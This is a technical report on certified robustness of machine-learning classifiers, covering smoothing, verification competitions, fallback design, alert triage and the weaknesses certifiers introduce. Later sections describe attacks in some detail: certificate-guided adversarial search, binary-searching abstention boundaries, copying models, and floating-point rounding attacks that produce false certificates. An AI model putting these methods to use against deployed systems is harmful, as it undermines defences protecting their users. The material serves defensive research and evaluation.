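| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Teacher | 73.6% | 42.0% | about 0 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Certified training | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Teacher | 46.8% | 33.2% | about 0 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Certified training | 40.1% | 31.1% | 28.2% |

The zeros are estimates from ten images per setting. Certified training lowered ordinary accuracy by 7 to 20 percentage points, and the certified models also did somewhat worse under attack, but the team knows much more precisely how robust its model is. As *LiST* (2026), a paper on Lipschitz-limited networks, points out, certified accuracy is a lower limit on a model's true robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper limit. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the certified model's true robust accuracy is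 between 65.1 and 68.4 per cent, while the teacher's could be anywhere from about 0 to 72.4 per cent. The certified model makes sense for a team that expects attackers to find a stronger attack than AutoAttack.

Mangal and colleagues argue that this cost is not inevitable. If inputs with different correct labels are always at least twice the budget apart, some function exists that is accurate, robust and easy to certify. The proof doesn't show how to train such a function, and a network may need much more capacity to approximate it. Hu and colleagues' billion-parameter Lipschitz networks are encouraging because their results kept improving with size. Interval-based training looks less promising. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, retuned old and new methods under the same rules and found that progress at larger budgets had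 stalled. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the original method was still among the best when ordinary accuracy was the priority.

### Is this worth it if real attackers ignore norms?

Mangal and colleagues defend norm-bounded robustness as a minimum requirement, partly because nobody can define "looks the same to a person" formally enough to prove anything about it. If a second model judged similarity, an attacker might fool both models at once. They add that methods built for norms carry over to other changes. For example, a certifier can limit the angle of a rotation instead of the change to each pixel.

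That extension works in the laboratory. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a test that used a generative network to distort images by a controlled amount, then certified a classifier over a range of amounts. For shear, which slants an image sideways, the certifier succeeded on 76 of 100 images at a setting of 0.1 but on 4 at 0.2. Developers can use a drop like that to decide what to retrain. The ranges can be very small, though. One benchmark in this year's verification competition covers camera movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre.

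The minimum-requirement argument is sound within limits. Passing the test is not evidence of robustness to larger changes, and at 8/255 the requirement raised the ordinary error rate in the table from 26 to 46 per cent. An attacker who can rotate the picture does not need subtle noise. The higher error rate is easiest to justify where attackers must keep their changes small, for instance because a person will also look at the input. Elsewhere, a team would do better to certify against the change it expects, or to put the effort into another control.

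### How large is a large radius?

A team also has to decide which radius to require, and it can't do that from the number alone. Cullen and colleagues give the example of a certificate of radius 2. All the other samples might lie within that distance in one dataset, and none in another.

It is useful to compare a certified radius with D, the distance to the nearest real input that has a different correct label. Two certified regions with different labels cannot overlap, so if a model certifies both inputs correctly at the same radius, that radius must be less than D/2. If D is 10, a radius of 0.5 is a tenth of this limit, and an attacker may have plenty of room beyond the certified radius to change the input without changing what it shows. If D is 1.2, the limit is 0.6, so the same radius is close to the most that any accurate model could achieve.

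If two inputs have different correct labels and the certified radius around one exceeds the distance between them, the model must give both the same label, so it misclassifies at least one.

A team can also compare the radius with the difference between repeated records of the same thing. If two photographs of one road sign, taken a second apart, differ by far more than the radius, the certificate covers only a small part of the variation in ordinary use. The team can measure both distances on its own data before training a model. Cullen and colleagues also suggest mapping where the test samples lie among all possible inputs, which would show the regions that a test leaves out.

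### Certified accuracy as a condition for release

Once a team has chosen a norm and a radius, it can require a minimum certified accuracy before it releases a model. Mangal and colleagues prove that an attacker limited to that radius cannot push the model's accuracy below its certified accuracy, provided that differently labelled inputs are at least twice the radius apart and small changes never alter the correct label.

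The theorem concerns certified accuracy over all the inputs the model might receive, but a team measures it on a sample. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the sample average is likely to be from the true one. With 10,000 test inputs, the true certified accuracy is at most 1.5 percentage points below the measured figure, at 99 per cent confidence. The margin is 4.8 points with 1,000 inputs and 15 with 100. A team that needs 60 per cent certified accuracy should therefore require 61.5 per cent on a test of 10,000 inputs.

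This calculation fails if developers have already used the test data to tune the model. Kaulen and colleagues say this is common in the field, and when they tuned on separate data instead, the test results were worse every time. The release test therefore needs data that the developers have never used.

The score also applies to only one set of weights. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks on MNIST that differed only in the random numbers used in training. The standard deviation of their ordinary accuracies was just 0.06 points, but their certified accuracies at a budget of 0.007 averaged 54 per cent with a standard deviation of 29 points. On images of frost on Mars, the largest standard deviation in certified accuracy was 12 points. The spread may be smaller for models built to be certified, since these networks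 had ordinary training, and Le and Cao tested each on only 100 inputs. Still, a team that retrains a model, even with the same recipe, should certify it again.

Choosing between models by certified accuracy takes care, because the certifier may leave some images unresolved. Ladner and colleagues report results for two image networks trained for the same budget of 2/255 on CIFAR-10. The standard network had 66.0 per cent certified accuracy, but the certifier ran out of time on another 6.6 per cent of images. The wider one had 60.3 per cent, with 14.3 per cent unresolved. Robust accuracy could therefore be as high as 72.6 per cent for the standard network and 74.6 per cent for the wider one, so it is not known which is more robust, though the standard network has the better guarantee. The wider network also had higher ordinary accuracy, 85.4 per cent against 83.5.

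Kaulen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing training methods across the full range of trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy. On TinyImageNet, one method was best for teams that put ordinary accuracy first and another for teams that put guarantees first, a difference that a single score per method would have hidden. They also found that on CIFAR-10, reducing the time limit from 1,000 seconds per image to 100 led to the same conclusions and cut the certifying time for one method from 1,311 hours to 208.

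Buyers may also see an average certified radius for smoothed models. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) proves that a classifier that always gives the same answer can have an arbitrarily large average, because its radius grows with the noise level. The paper also reports that training methods which raised the average made models less robust on hard inputs. Certified accuracy at a stated radius is harder to inflate in this way.

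### How researchers compare certifiers

The best-organised comparison of certifiers is the annual verification competition, VNN-COMP. The organisers run the submitted tools on rented cloud computers of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a property to check and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for proving the property or finding a counterexample, earns nothing if it runs out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers scale the scores so that every benchmark counts equally.

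In 2026, 13 tools competed on 24 benchmarks in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, scored 2,344 points and settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, about 94 per cent. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 2,279 points and 3,108 problems settled. PyRAT was third with 1,814 points. A simple entry, meant to show what a non-expert could achieve, settled 46 per cent.

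These results limit the claim that certification belongs mainly in training. Proofs after training are practical for small networks, such as the competition's 300-unit networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Developers can also use counterexamples to repair a model before release, and over a third of the problems that α,β-CROWN settled ended in one.

The competition also shows that certifiers have bugs. The organisers marked 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool as incorrect or lacking a counterexample, and one from the winner. Anyone can check a claimed counterexample by running the network on it, but a claimed proof is much harder to check. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that another program can check. Meanwhile, a team could run two independent certifiers on the same model before relying on a score.

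The competition's rankings don't show which kind of certifier to choose. The entrants vote on which benchmarks count, and the winning team proposed seven of the 24. More importantly, as Cullen and colleagues pointed out in 2025, the competition leaves out randomized smoothing and Lipschitz methods. That was still true in 2026, although two tools also offered a statistical method with probabilistic guarantees. These methods are hard to include because every tool must analyse the network it is given, whereas smoothing certifies a different, noise-averaged classifier and Lipschitz methods need a specially built network. A fair comparison would give each approach the same task, radius and computing budget and let it train its own model. Cullen and colleagues want such comparisons to report memory use, running time and how well the work divides among processors.

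### What a buyer can conclude from one score

Suppose a vendor reports 65 per cent certified accuracy at 2/255 on 10,000 fresh test images. If the theorem's conditions hold, a buyer can conclude that an attacker limited to changes of that size cannot push this model's average accuracy much below 65 per cent on similar images. An attacker who can choose which image to alter will choose from the other 35 per cent, so fewer than 65 per cent of attacks may fail. The score also doesn't rule out a backdoor, a hidden fault planted during training that makes the model misbehave on inputs containing a trigger.

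The guarantee also lapses when live data stop resembling the test data, because the score is an average over a particular mix of inputs. *Available Guardrails* (2026) measures this effect on a related kind of certificate, which guarantees how often a system is right on the inputs it answers. In a test on requests to a virtual assistant, the share of correct answers under the old settings fell to 75 per cent when 30 per cent of the requests were outside the assistant's scope. Adjusting for the new mix restored it to 94 per cent, but the system then answered only 46 per cent of requests. The adjustment can't work when the inputs look the same but the correct answers have changed, and the system then needs fresh labels.

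*Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives two conditions under which a guarantee can provably hold despite some change in the data. The team must have a limit on how far, on average, the live inputs have moved from the test inputs, and the relationship between inputs and correct labels must not have changed. The team can estimate the movement from unlabelled live data, but cannot use that data to check whether the relationship has changed. For a security team, even the limit on movement is doubtful, because attackers influence which inputs arrive.

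## How can a running system act on certificates?

A deployed system has to decide how to act on each certificate without knowing the correct label. Lorenz and colleagues describe a simple loop that returns an answer if it is certified and otherwise sends the input to a fallback. For each input, the loop could run as follows.

1. Run the certifier to get a label and its certified radius.
2. If the radius is at least a chosen minimum, T, accept the label and act on it.
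3. If it is smaller, or there is no certificate, abstain and send the input to the fallback.

Ordinary program code should compare the radius with T, because models do not reliably recognize when to hand off a request. *Lost in the Fallback* (2026) tested models that pick one action from a fixed list, including a fallback for requests they should not handle. Good overall accuracy did not guarantee that a model chose the fallback when the rules required it, and failures persisted even when the researchers supplied the correct category.

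### What should handle the rejected inputs?

The right fallback depends on how long an answer can wait. Lorenz and colleagues contrast spam filtering with obstacle detection in a vehicle. A mail server can hold a doubtful message for hours, but a moving car has to respond at once. They point out that time or money is short in nearly every real system, so a fallback usually lowers either the quality of the decisions or the availability of the service.

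Sometimes the system can request a new input. *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* (2026) studies a checker for passport-style photographs that can accept a picture, reject it or request a retake. A retake helps when an honest person has sent a poor picture, but someone who alters pictures on purpose will alter the next one too.

A backup model is cheaper than a human reviewer. *Hierarchical Fallback Architecture for High Risk Online Machine Learning Inference* (2025) recommends backups that use different data from the main model, because a backup that never used a failed data source keeps working. That paper is about outages, but the reasoning also applies to attacks. An attacker who alters a file's contents doesn't change the sender's history, so the attack is less likely to fool a backup that relies on that history. A weaker model that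 reads the same altered contents is an easier target, and attackers can reach it by making the main model abstain.

### Who sets the minimum radius?

The people who build the certifier can't choose T alone, because it depends on information that others have. Security staff can estimate how much an attacker could change an input, the manager responsible for wrong decisions can say how much harm one does, and whoever runs the fallback knows how many inputs it can take. The model's developers can then report what share of clean inputs the certifier would accept at each radius.

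Suppose the smoothed ResNet-50 from the earlier ImageNet results receives 10,000 images a day. A minimum radius T of 0.25 leaves 3,509 images for the fallback, and a minimum of 0.5 leaves 4,535. If the fallback can take 3,600, T cannot go much above 0.25. If security staff believe that attackers can make changes of 0.5, the organisation has to enlarge the fallback, find a better model or accept that its certificates don't cover those attackers. It should also fix T in advance, because if the system lowers T whenever the queue gets long, an attacker can lower it by filling the queue.

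Whether to accept an answer also depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose a human review costs $2, reviewers are always right, and an accepted mistake costs $50. Accepting an answer is then cheaper than reviewing it only if the chance that it is wrong is below 4 per cent. Chow's rule, one of the methods in the photograph study, follows the same logic by abstaining when the model's highest score falls below a threshold. A certificate alone would not meet the 4 per cent standard, since about 10 per cent of the ResNet's certified answers were wrong on clean images even at a radius of 0.75.

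The two mistakes are rarely equally harmful. An email filter that labels malware harmless may let in an intruder, while one that labels an invoice malicious only delays it. An attacker who sends malware wants the "harmless" label, so the filter could require a certificate only for that label and quarantine any file labeled malicious, certified or not. The photograph study's comparison includes a similar design, with separate thresholds for accepting and rejecting.

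### Replacing most of the computation with a proxy

Smoothing needs thousands of model runs for every input. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski) proposes a faster substitute called a proxy certificate. The paper's full procedure uses 2,000 runs per ImageNet image, 50 for the label and 1,950 for the certificate. The proxy keeps the first 50 and replaces the other 1,950 with one. It adds noise to the image once, runs the model, and approves the label if the label's score is above a threshold.

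They set the threshold with conformal risk control, a general method for keeping a system's average error within a chosen limit, such as 5 per cent.

1. Collect a few hundred unlabelled inputs from the same source as the future clean inputs, leaving out any that developers used to train the model.
2. Run the full certifier on each one and record whether it succeeds at the required radius.
3. Add noise to each input once, run the model, and record the score for the chosen label.
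4. For any candidate threshold, count the false approvals, meaning inputs that score above the threshold although the full certifier failed on them.
5. Choose the lowest threshold at which (false approvals + 1)/(number of inputs + 1) is within an adjusted limit.

Adding 1 counts the next, unseen input as a false approval, which makes the estimate cautious. The adjustment allows for an attacker who changes the input by up to the radius r and so raises the chance that the proxy approves it. Smoothing limits how far that chance can rise, which gives an adjusted limit of Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ), or about 2.7 per cent when r is 0.14 and σ is 0.5. With 500 calibration inputs, the threshold can therefore allow at most 12 false approvals, because (12 + 1)/501 is 2.6 per cent and (13 + 1)/501 is 2.8 per cent.

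The guarantee is that, even if an attacker can change every input by up to r, on average at most 5 per cent of all inputs will both get the proxy's approval and carry a label the attacker has changed.

An operator can use the proxy alone or in a hybrid that runs the full certifier on every input the proxy rejects. Zargarbashi and colleagues call this second step a "fallback", but it does not involve a human reviewer. The operator still needs a way to handle inputs that fail both tests.

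### A day with 10,000 images

Their main ImageNet results are for the ResNet-50 with σ at 0.5 and a required radius of 0.14. They report certified accuracy and certified ratio, the share of all images that a method approves, whether or not the label is right. The table scales both to 10,000 clean images a day.

| Method | Model runs | Approved | Approved with the right label | Approved although the full certifier fails | Left for the fallback |
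|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full smoothing | 20 million | 7,006 | 5,608 | 0 | 2,994 |
| Proxy alone | 510,000 | 5,611 | 4,853 | 229 | 4,389 |
| Hybrid | 8.3 million | 7,235 | 5,608 to 5,837 | 229 | 2,765 |

The hybrid's range follows from the other rows, because the hybrid approves everything that full smoothing approves plus the proxy's 229 false approvals. Its reported number of runs may be slightly too low. The figure of 829 runs per image implies that the proxy rejected 39.9 per cent of images, but the results for the proxy alone imply 43.9 per cent, which would bring the total to about 9.1 million runs.

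Full smoothing certifies 7,006 images, but about one in five of them (1,398) are labelled incorrectly even without an attack. These mistakes never reach the fallback, so even a perfect fallback would leave 14 per cent of the day's images wrong. Raising the minimum radius to 0.5 would cut the accepted mistakes to about 700 and send 1,541 more images to the fallback, or roughly two extra reviews for each mistake avoided.

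If people do the reviews, their time costs far more than the computing. At the speed Cohen and colleagues reported for a 2018 graphics card, 20 million runs take about six hours. *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (Li, 2026) gives 20 to 30 alerts an hour as a security analyst's typical pace. Checking a photograph may be quicker, but at that pace 2,994 images would take 100 to 150 hours. Using the proxy alone would save those six hours of computing but add 1,395 images to the queue, which is 47 to 70 hours of work.

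The proxy alone makes more sense when the model is much larger, when answers are needed within a fraction of a second, or when the fallback uses few resources. The hybrid saves computing without lengthening the queue, but its advantage shrinks as the required radius grows. At a radius of 0.5 it needs 1,512 runs per image, only a quarter fewer than full smoothing, and the proxy alone approves 29 per cent of images, compared with 55 per cent. At 0.75 the adjusted limit falls below 0.1 per cent. Conformal risk control then needs at least about 1,200 calibration inputs to approve anything, but Zargarbashi and colleagues used between 200 and 500 in their main tests.

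### What an average guarantee gives up

Ordinary smoothing limits the chance of a false radius for each input separately. The proxy limits bad approvals to 5 per cent of all the day's inputs, so it would permit 500 in 10,000, regardless of which inputs they were. The error rate among approvals can be higher than 5 per cent. If the proxy approved 5,611 images and 500 were bad, that rate would be about 9 per cent.

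In tests, the rate of false approvals varied by class and by score. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.12, the full certifier would have failed to certify about 6 per cent of the images that the proxy approved. The figure was about 12 per cent for cats and deer and 4 per cent for ships. Among images that scored just above the threshold, 10 to 11 per cent were false approvals, compared with 0.1 per cent of the top-scoring tenth. Setting a separate threshold for each class would even out some of these differences, but it requires more calibration data.

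Zargarbashi and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't control which clean inputs arrive. This is reasonable for a photo archive but poor for a security system, where the attacker can choose to start from a deer that scores just above the threshold. The attacker may also be able to retry. Because the proxy draws fresh noise for every submission, an altered image with a 10 per cent chance of approval would have about a 65 per cent chance of getting through at least once in ten attempts.

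They recommend the method for uses that can tolerate a limited error rate, such as auditing datasets, monitoring robustness or handling a large flow of content. An operator who needs a guarantee for each input could reverse the hybrid, running the full certifier only on images that the proxy accepts. In the one-day example above, that would take about 11.5 million runs and certify 5,382 images, with the same pointwise guarantee as full smoothing.

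### Certified triage of security alerts

Conformal methods can also limit wrong labels directly, without considering any change to the input. Li applies them to the task of matching alerts from network intrusion detection systems to techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods, so that the right response can follow.

Li's system uses a language model to give each technique a probability, and sets a threshold from 200 labelled alerts. If exactly one technique clears the threshold, the system applies that label automatically; otherwise it sends the alert to an analyst. With the error limit set at 5 per cent, on average at most 5 per cent of all alerts will receive a wrong automatic label.

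A system that never acts also satisfies this guarantee. Let A be the share of alerts that the system labels automatically, and Q the share of those labels that are wrong. The guarantee limits only the product A × Q, so a system that acts on 5 per cent of alerts could be wrong every time. Li therefore adds a floor on A. If the system acts on at least a share ρ of alerts and the limit on wrong labels is α, two useful limits follow:

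Q ≤ α/ρ, and the share of alerts that get a correct automatic label is at least ρ − α.

With α at 5 per cent and ρ at 80 per cent, at most 6.25 per cent of automatic labels are wrong, and at least 75 per cent of alerts get a correct automatic label. To show that the system meets the floor, the operator measures A on fresh alerts and subtracts a margin for sampling error. At 90 per cent confidence, the margin is 3 percentage points with 1,288 alerts and 21 percentage points with 26.

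Li tested six language models on three datasets with four error limits, 72 combinations in all. In 65 of them, the share of wrong automatic labels stayed within the limit in all five random splits of the data. With a 5 per cent limit, an average of 83.4 per cent of alerts got a correct automatic label, and 16 of the 18 pairs of model and dataset demonstrably reached at least 50 per cent.

One of the two failures shows why the floor matters. On traffic from internet-connected devices, the model Gemma-2 9B gave wrong automatic labels to only 3.6 per cent of all alerts, which was within the limit, so an operator who checked only that figure would have deployed it. But it automatically labelled fewer than 10 per cent of alerts, and 36.3 per cent of those labels were wrong.

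Li recommends four stages that would catch this:

1. Use unlabelled alerts to check whether any threshold could let the model act often enough.
2. Set the threshold on labelled alerts.
3. Measure the action rate on separate alerts and compare it with the floor.
4. Deploy the system, giving analysts the leading candidate techniques for each alert that it doesn't label.

The test was easier than real work because each dataset had two or three techniques, while the full catalogue has more than 600, and Li left out harmless traffic. Abstention also added little when the model was already accurate. On one dataset, Qwen-3 8B mislabelled 3.3 per cent of alerts when it always answered and 3.0 per cent with the certified rule. Thresholds also transferred poorly between networks. In the worst case, a threshold set on one network's data produced no wrong labels on another's, but the system labelled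 only 4.3 per cent of alerts.

Li's certificate limits how often the system is wrong if future alerts resemble the calibration alerts. An attacker who reshapes traffic to look like another technique breaks that condition. A robustness certificate needs no assumption about where inputs come from, but it covers only small changes to an input and doesn't show that the label is right.

| Guarantee | What it limits | Holds for | Covers altered inputs? | Concerns the correct label? |
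|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing certificate | Changes to the model's answer | Each input, with 99.9% confidence | Yes, within the radius | No |
| Proxy certificate | Approved answers that an attacker has changed | The average over inputs | Yes, within the radius | No |
| Alert-triage certificate | Wrong automatic labels | The average over alerts | No | Yes |

A system could act only when a single technique clears the threshold and the label has a large enough radius. The radius condition makes the system act less often. This cannot increase the share of alerts that get a wrong automatic label, so Li's limit still holds. The operator would need to measure the action rate again, because it might fall below the floor.

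### Adding other signals

An operator usually knows more about an input than its certified radius. An anomaly detector may flag a file as unusual, the sender may have a good record, and a mistake on the account may be especially harmful. Cullen and colleagues ask how a system should use a certificate alongside this information. The answer depends heavily on how the system combines the signals.

The safest way to combine a certificate with other signals is to make each one a separate requirement. The system accepts an answer only if the radius is at least T, the anomaly score is low and the sender is in good standing. The extra requirements only make acceptance harder, so the result derived earlier still holds. To get a wrong answer accepted, an attacker must move a correctly labelled, certified input by more than its own radius plus T.

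If a system adds the certified radius and other signals, such as the sender's record, into one score, the operator can no longer say how far an attacker must move an input. If a good sender record can make up for a small radius, an attacker who takes over a trusted account can get an answer accepted with almost no radius. The combined score may still catch more ordinary attacks.

A compromise is to let other signals set T, for example 0.5 for unknown senders and 0.25 for established ones. The guarantee then holds only at the lowest T for which an attacker can qualify, so the signal has to be hard to fake. A sender's verified identity is a better choice than an anomaly score computed from the file, because the attacker can adjust the file to improve the score.

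The system can freely combine signals to order the fallback's queue, as long as reviewers eventually see every file in it. A poor ordering then delays a dangerous file but doesn't release it. If reviewers never reach the end of the queue, the ordering determines which files go unreviewed, so it needs the same care as T.

There is little direct evidence on how well such combinations work against attackers who adapt. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes a proposal to show analysts calibrated confidence and signs of uncertainty alongside cost-based thresholds. Its developers evaluated it on a network traffic benchmark. The survey also describes a 2019 method that chooses which alerts to inspect when analysts are short of time, but its developers tested it in simulation against a fixed set of threats.

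### Guarantees across a pipeline

A model's label normally feeds a second step, such as a rule that quarantines a file. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the simplest case in which the guarantee carries over to that step. If the model's output is the same for every input within the radius, and the second step is deterministic and receives only that output, then the second step's output is the same too. The argument fails if the second step is random, if it runs before the model instead, or if later results feed back into the model. It also fails if the second step reads anything else the attacker can change, such as the file's name.

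Passing on the radius as well as the label needs more care, because the certificate guarantees only the label. Suppose a mail gateway opens a file on an isolated computer whenever the radius is below 0.5. With smoothing, changing the input by a distance d can raise or lower the radius by up to d, ignoring sampling error. A change of 0.2 could therefore move a file's radius from 0.6 to anywhere between 0.4 and 0.8, so the gateway might or might not isolate the file. The gateway's decision is guaranteed against changes of up to d only if the radius is at least d away from the threshold.

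The accept-or-fall-back loop's guarantee can fail even when every certificate in it is true. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) studies cascades, in which a second certified model answers whenever the first fails to certify its answer. Suppose the first model labels a picture of a dog "fox" but cannot certify it. The second labels it "dog" with a certificate, so the system returns "dog" as a certified answer. An attacker then changes the picture slightly so that the first model certifies "fox". The system now returns "fox", although the change was within the radius it had certified for "dog".

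A human fallback doesn't remove the problem. A reviewer would have corrected the first model's "fox" on the original picture, but the altered picture never reaches the reviewer. The first model's certificate correctly implies that that model's label hasn't changed, but not that the whole system would have given the same answer to the original.

Mangal, Wang and colleagues designed an attack that exploits this weakness and tested it on existing cascades for MNIST and CIFAR-10. In the worst case, it found an adversarial example within the certified radius for 88 per cent of the images that a cascade had labelled correctly and certified. One cascade had a reported certified accuracy of 97 per cent, but the attack reduced its accuracy to 11 per cent. The cascades' accuracy under attack was almost always lower than the certified accuracy of their best single model.

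They offer weighted voting among the models as a replacement and prove that its certificates are sound. Their analysis also implies a simpler check: a cascade's certificate is valid if the last model certifies the label at the required radius and every earlier model gave the same label. Both remedies require running every model on every input, which removes most of the computational saving that makes a cascade attractive. The proxy hybrid needs neither remedy, because the same smoothed model supplies the label whichever test approves it.

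Longer pipelines need a way to combine the guarantees for their parts. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) combines the limits for separate layers into one formula for the largest initial change the whole pipeline can withstand. For statistical guarantees, *GenOS* (2026) adds the error bounds of the stages, so three stages with bounds of 2 per cent have a total bound of 6 per cent.

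Adding the failure rates of several controls is cautious, but multiplying them can be badly wrong. Two controls that each miss 5 per cent of attacks will both miss only 0.25 per cent if their failures are independent. But an attacker who designs a file to pass both makes them fail together, and the share that gets through could be as high as 5 per cent. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) calculates guarantees without assuming independence, but its calculation doubles in size with each added stage and was tested on at most four. Its guarantee also lapses whenever anyone upgrades a model in the pipeline.

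Certification is hard to confine to one stage in practice. *Landseer* (2026), a survey and test of machine learning defences, finds that many depend on more than the stage at which they nominally operate. Smoothing, for example, takes a vote at run time but usually needs a model trained on noisy data. In *Secure Semantic Communications via AI Defenses*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe a similar difficulty in communication systems that use learned models to encode and decode messages. An error in one model can spread through the rest even when every packet arrives intact. They list combining defences across layers and certifying a deployed system among the open problems.

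## What new weaknesses does a certifier add to a system?

A certifier gives attackers one more program to study, deceive or overload. Security practitioners commonly sort attacks by whether they damage confidentiality (information reaches only the people entitled to it), integrity (results are correct) or availability (the system works when people need it).

### Confidentiality: how a radius helps an attacker

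An attacker looking for a small change that alters a label usually works by trial and error. Publishing a certified radius removes much of the guesswork. If a system labels a picture "dog" with a certified radius of 0.4, no change smaller than 0.4 can alter the label, so the attacker can start with slightly larger ones.

The radius also helps the attacker after the label has changed. Suppose the attacker has a picture that is 1.5 away from the original, and the model wrongly labels it "fox" with a radius of 0.6. Every picture within 0.6 of it is also labelled "fox", so the attacker can move 0.59 back towards the original and keep the wrong label, which reduces the change to 0.91. The attacker can repeat this until the radius is close to zero.

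The certificate-guided attack in *Et Tu Certifications* was the first to work this way. Cullen and colleagues compared it with several standard attacks, of which PGD, which takes many steps of a fixed length, came closest to matching it. The table gives results against smoothed models with σ = 0.5.

| Images | Attack | Success rate | Median l2 change | Found the smallest change | Time per image |
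|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Certification-aware | 91% | 0.83 | 87% | 0.5 s |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 92% | 0.92 | 4% | 2.2 s |
| ImageNet | Certification-aware | 63% | 1.14 | 84% | 4.5 s |
| ImageNet | PGD | 82% | 2.05 | 13% | 51.5 s |

On CIFAR-10 the changes are barely harder to see. Spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, a change of 0.83 alters each value by 3.8 steps out of 255, and a change of 0.92 alters each by 4.2. The attack is also four times faster, which may matter more to someone attacking many images. The ImageNet medians exaggerate the difference, because each covers only the images on which that attack succeeded. PGD succeeded on more images, and some of the extra ones probably needed larger changes. Cullen and colleagues could also tune PGD on only 50 ImageNet images.

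They go too far in arguing that a certificate's protection is illusory if the attacker knows the certificate. Their attack never finds an adversarial example inside a certified radius, and the minimum distance derived earlier, R + T, holds however much the attacker knows. A published radius only helps the attacker find adversarial examples closer to that minimum, and find them faster.

A system that hides the radius can still reveal it by reporting vote shares as a measure of confidence, because anyone who knows the shares and σ can calculate the radius from the smoothing formula. Keeping σ secret as well doesn't help much, because the attack still outperformed the others when it used an estimate of σ. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend releasing only the label.

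An attacker can get around that by training a surrogate, a copy of the model built from its answers to many queries, then computing radii on the copy and trying the resulting adversarial examples on the original. Cullen and colleagues expect this to take the attacker much more effort, but they did not test it. *Robust Privacy* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes copying a smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier that returned only labels. The copies got worse as the noise increased, but so did the original, and the paper concludes that smoothing is not a defence against copying.

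A system that visibly abstains whenever the radius is below T also reveals where abstention begins. An attacker can submit points on the line between two images and, with a binary search of ten queries, locate where the system starts to abstain to within about a thousandth of the line's length. The operator can help disguise abstentions by returning the fallback's answers in the same form as the model's, but a long delay may still reveal which one answered.

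### Certified stability as a privacy protection

The same stability can protect the people whose data go into a model. If a health service tells users whether they are at high risk, someone who sees a user's result and knows everything about that user except their age may be able to work out the age fairly closely. Jin, Zhang and colleagues observe that a certificate limits such inferences, because every input within the radius gets the same label.

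Their proof is short. Suppose an observer knows that the input was either x or a particular neighbour x′ within the certified radius, and sees only the label. Let α be the chance that the certificate is false. With probability at least 1 − α, both inputs produce the same label and the observer can only guess. Even if the observer is right every time in the remaining cases, the chance of a correct answer is at most

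(1 − α)/2 + α = 1/2 + α/2.

With α at 1 per cent, that is 50.5 per cent, hardly better than tossing a coin.

The measured privacy benefit of smoothing depended on the attack. On insurance records, the attacker varied the age of a person labelled high-risk to find the youngest age that kept the label. Smoothing with σ at 1.0 gave a small gain in privacy for a large loss of accuracy. The median range of possible ages rose from 23.5 to 30.0 years, while the classifier's accuracy fell from 100 to 84 per cent.

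Smoothing worked much better against model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs a typical face for someone in the training data by altering an artificial picture and watching for changes in the label. The attack succeeded for 73 per cent of the targeted people against an unprotected classifier. With σ at 0.05 it succeeded for 21 per cent, and the classifier was still 98.4 per cent accurate. With σ at 0.10 success fell to 4 per cent, but accuracy had already dropped to 82 per cent at 0.08. Adding noise during training, the usual privacy method, cut the attack's success to 17 per cent only when accuracy fell to 62 per cent, whereas smoothing did so at 95 per cent accuracy. The smoothed classifier in this test always returned a label, using at most 100 noisy copies and no certificates, so the results are evidence for smoothing but the proof does not guarantee them.

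The proof also covers only the label. Inputs that share a label can have different radii, so publishing the radius would reveal some of what the label hides. Both the security and privacy research therefore support releasing only labels.

An operator should keep radii, vote shares and the noise level in internal records. In their 2025 position paper, Cullen and colleagues propose limiting access to people already trusted with the model. Limiting each user's queries slows attempts to copy the model or search for its boundaries. A determined attacker may still succeed, so the operator should choose T assuming the attacker knows every radius. Publishing the model's overall certified accuracy is much less risky because it doesn't reveal how far any particular input is from a different label.

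### Integrity: certificates that are false

A false certificate, unlike a spoofed one, states a radius within which the label does change, so anything the operator infers from it may also be wrong. One cause is rounding. Many neural networks use 32-bit floating-point numbers, which keep only about seven significant digits. The proofs behind certificates assume exact arithmetic, but rounding can introduce errors when the certifier calculates a radius and when the network calculates its scores.

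In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) attacked the certifier's calculation. If rounding makes a computed radius slightly too large, the certificate covers a thin shell of inputs that the proof does not.

1. Find the direction in which the nearest decision boundary lies.
2. Move the input in that direction by exactly the computed radius.
3. Try thousands of floating-point numbers next to that point, and keep any that change the label without exceeding the radius.

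The attack's success rate depended on how strictly they measured the change. It succeeded on about half of random linear classifiers when they used ordinary software, which can round the size of the change down, even though the classifiers' radii should have been exact. It succeeded on about 5 per cent when they required a provable upper limit on the size. For linear classifiers of handwritten digits, the highest rates were 23 per cent by the first measure and 0.16 per cent by the second.

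The tests measured changes to neural networks only in the ordinary way. A bound-propagation certifier wrongly approved 53 of 2,078 digit images at distances where the attack had already changed the label. A slower certifier, tested with a larger network, wrongly approved 1,531 of 9,671. The attack succeeded against randomized smoothing up to 21 per cent of the time, although the method allows for a failure rate of only 0.1 per cent.

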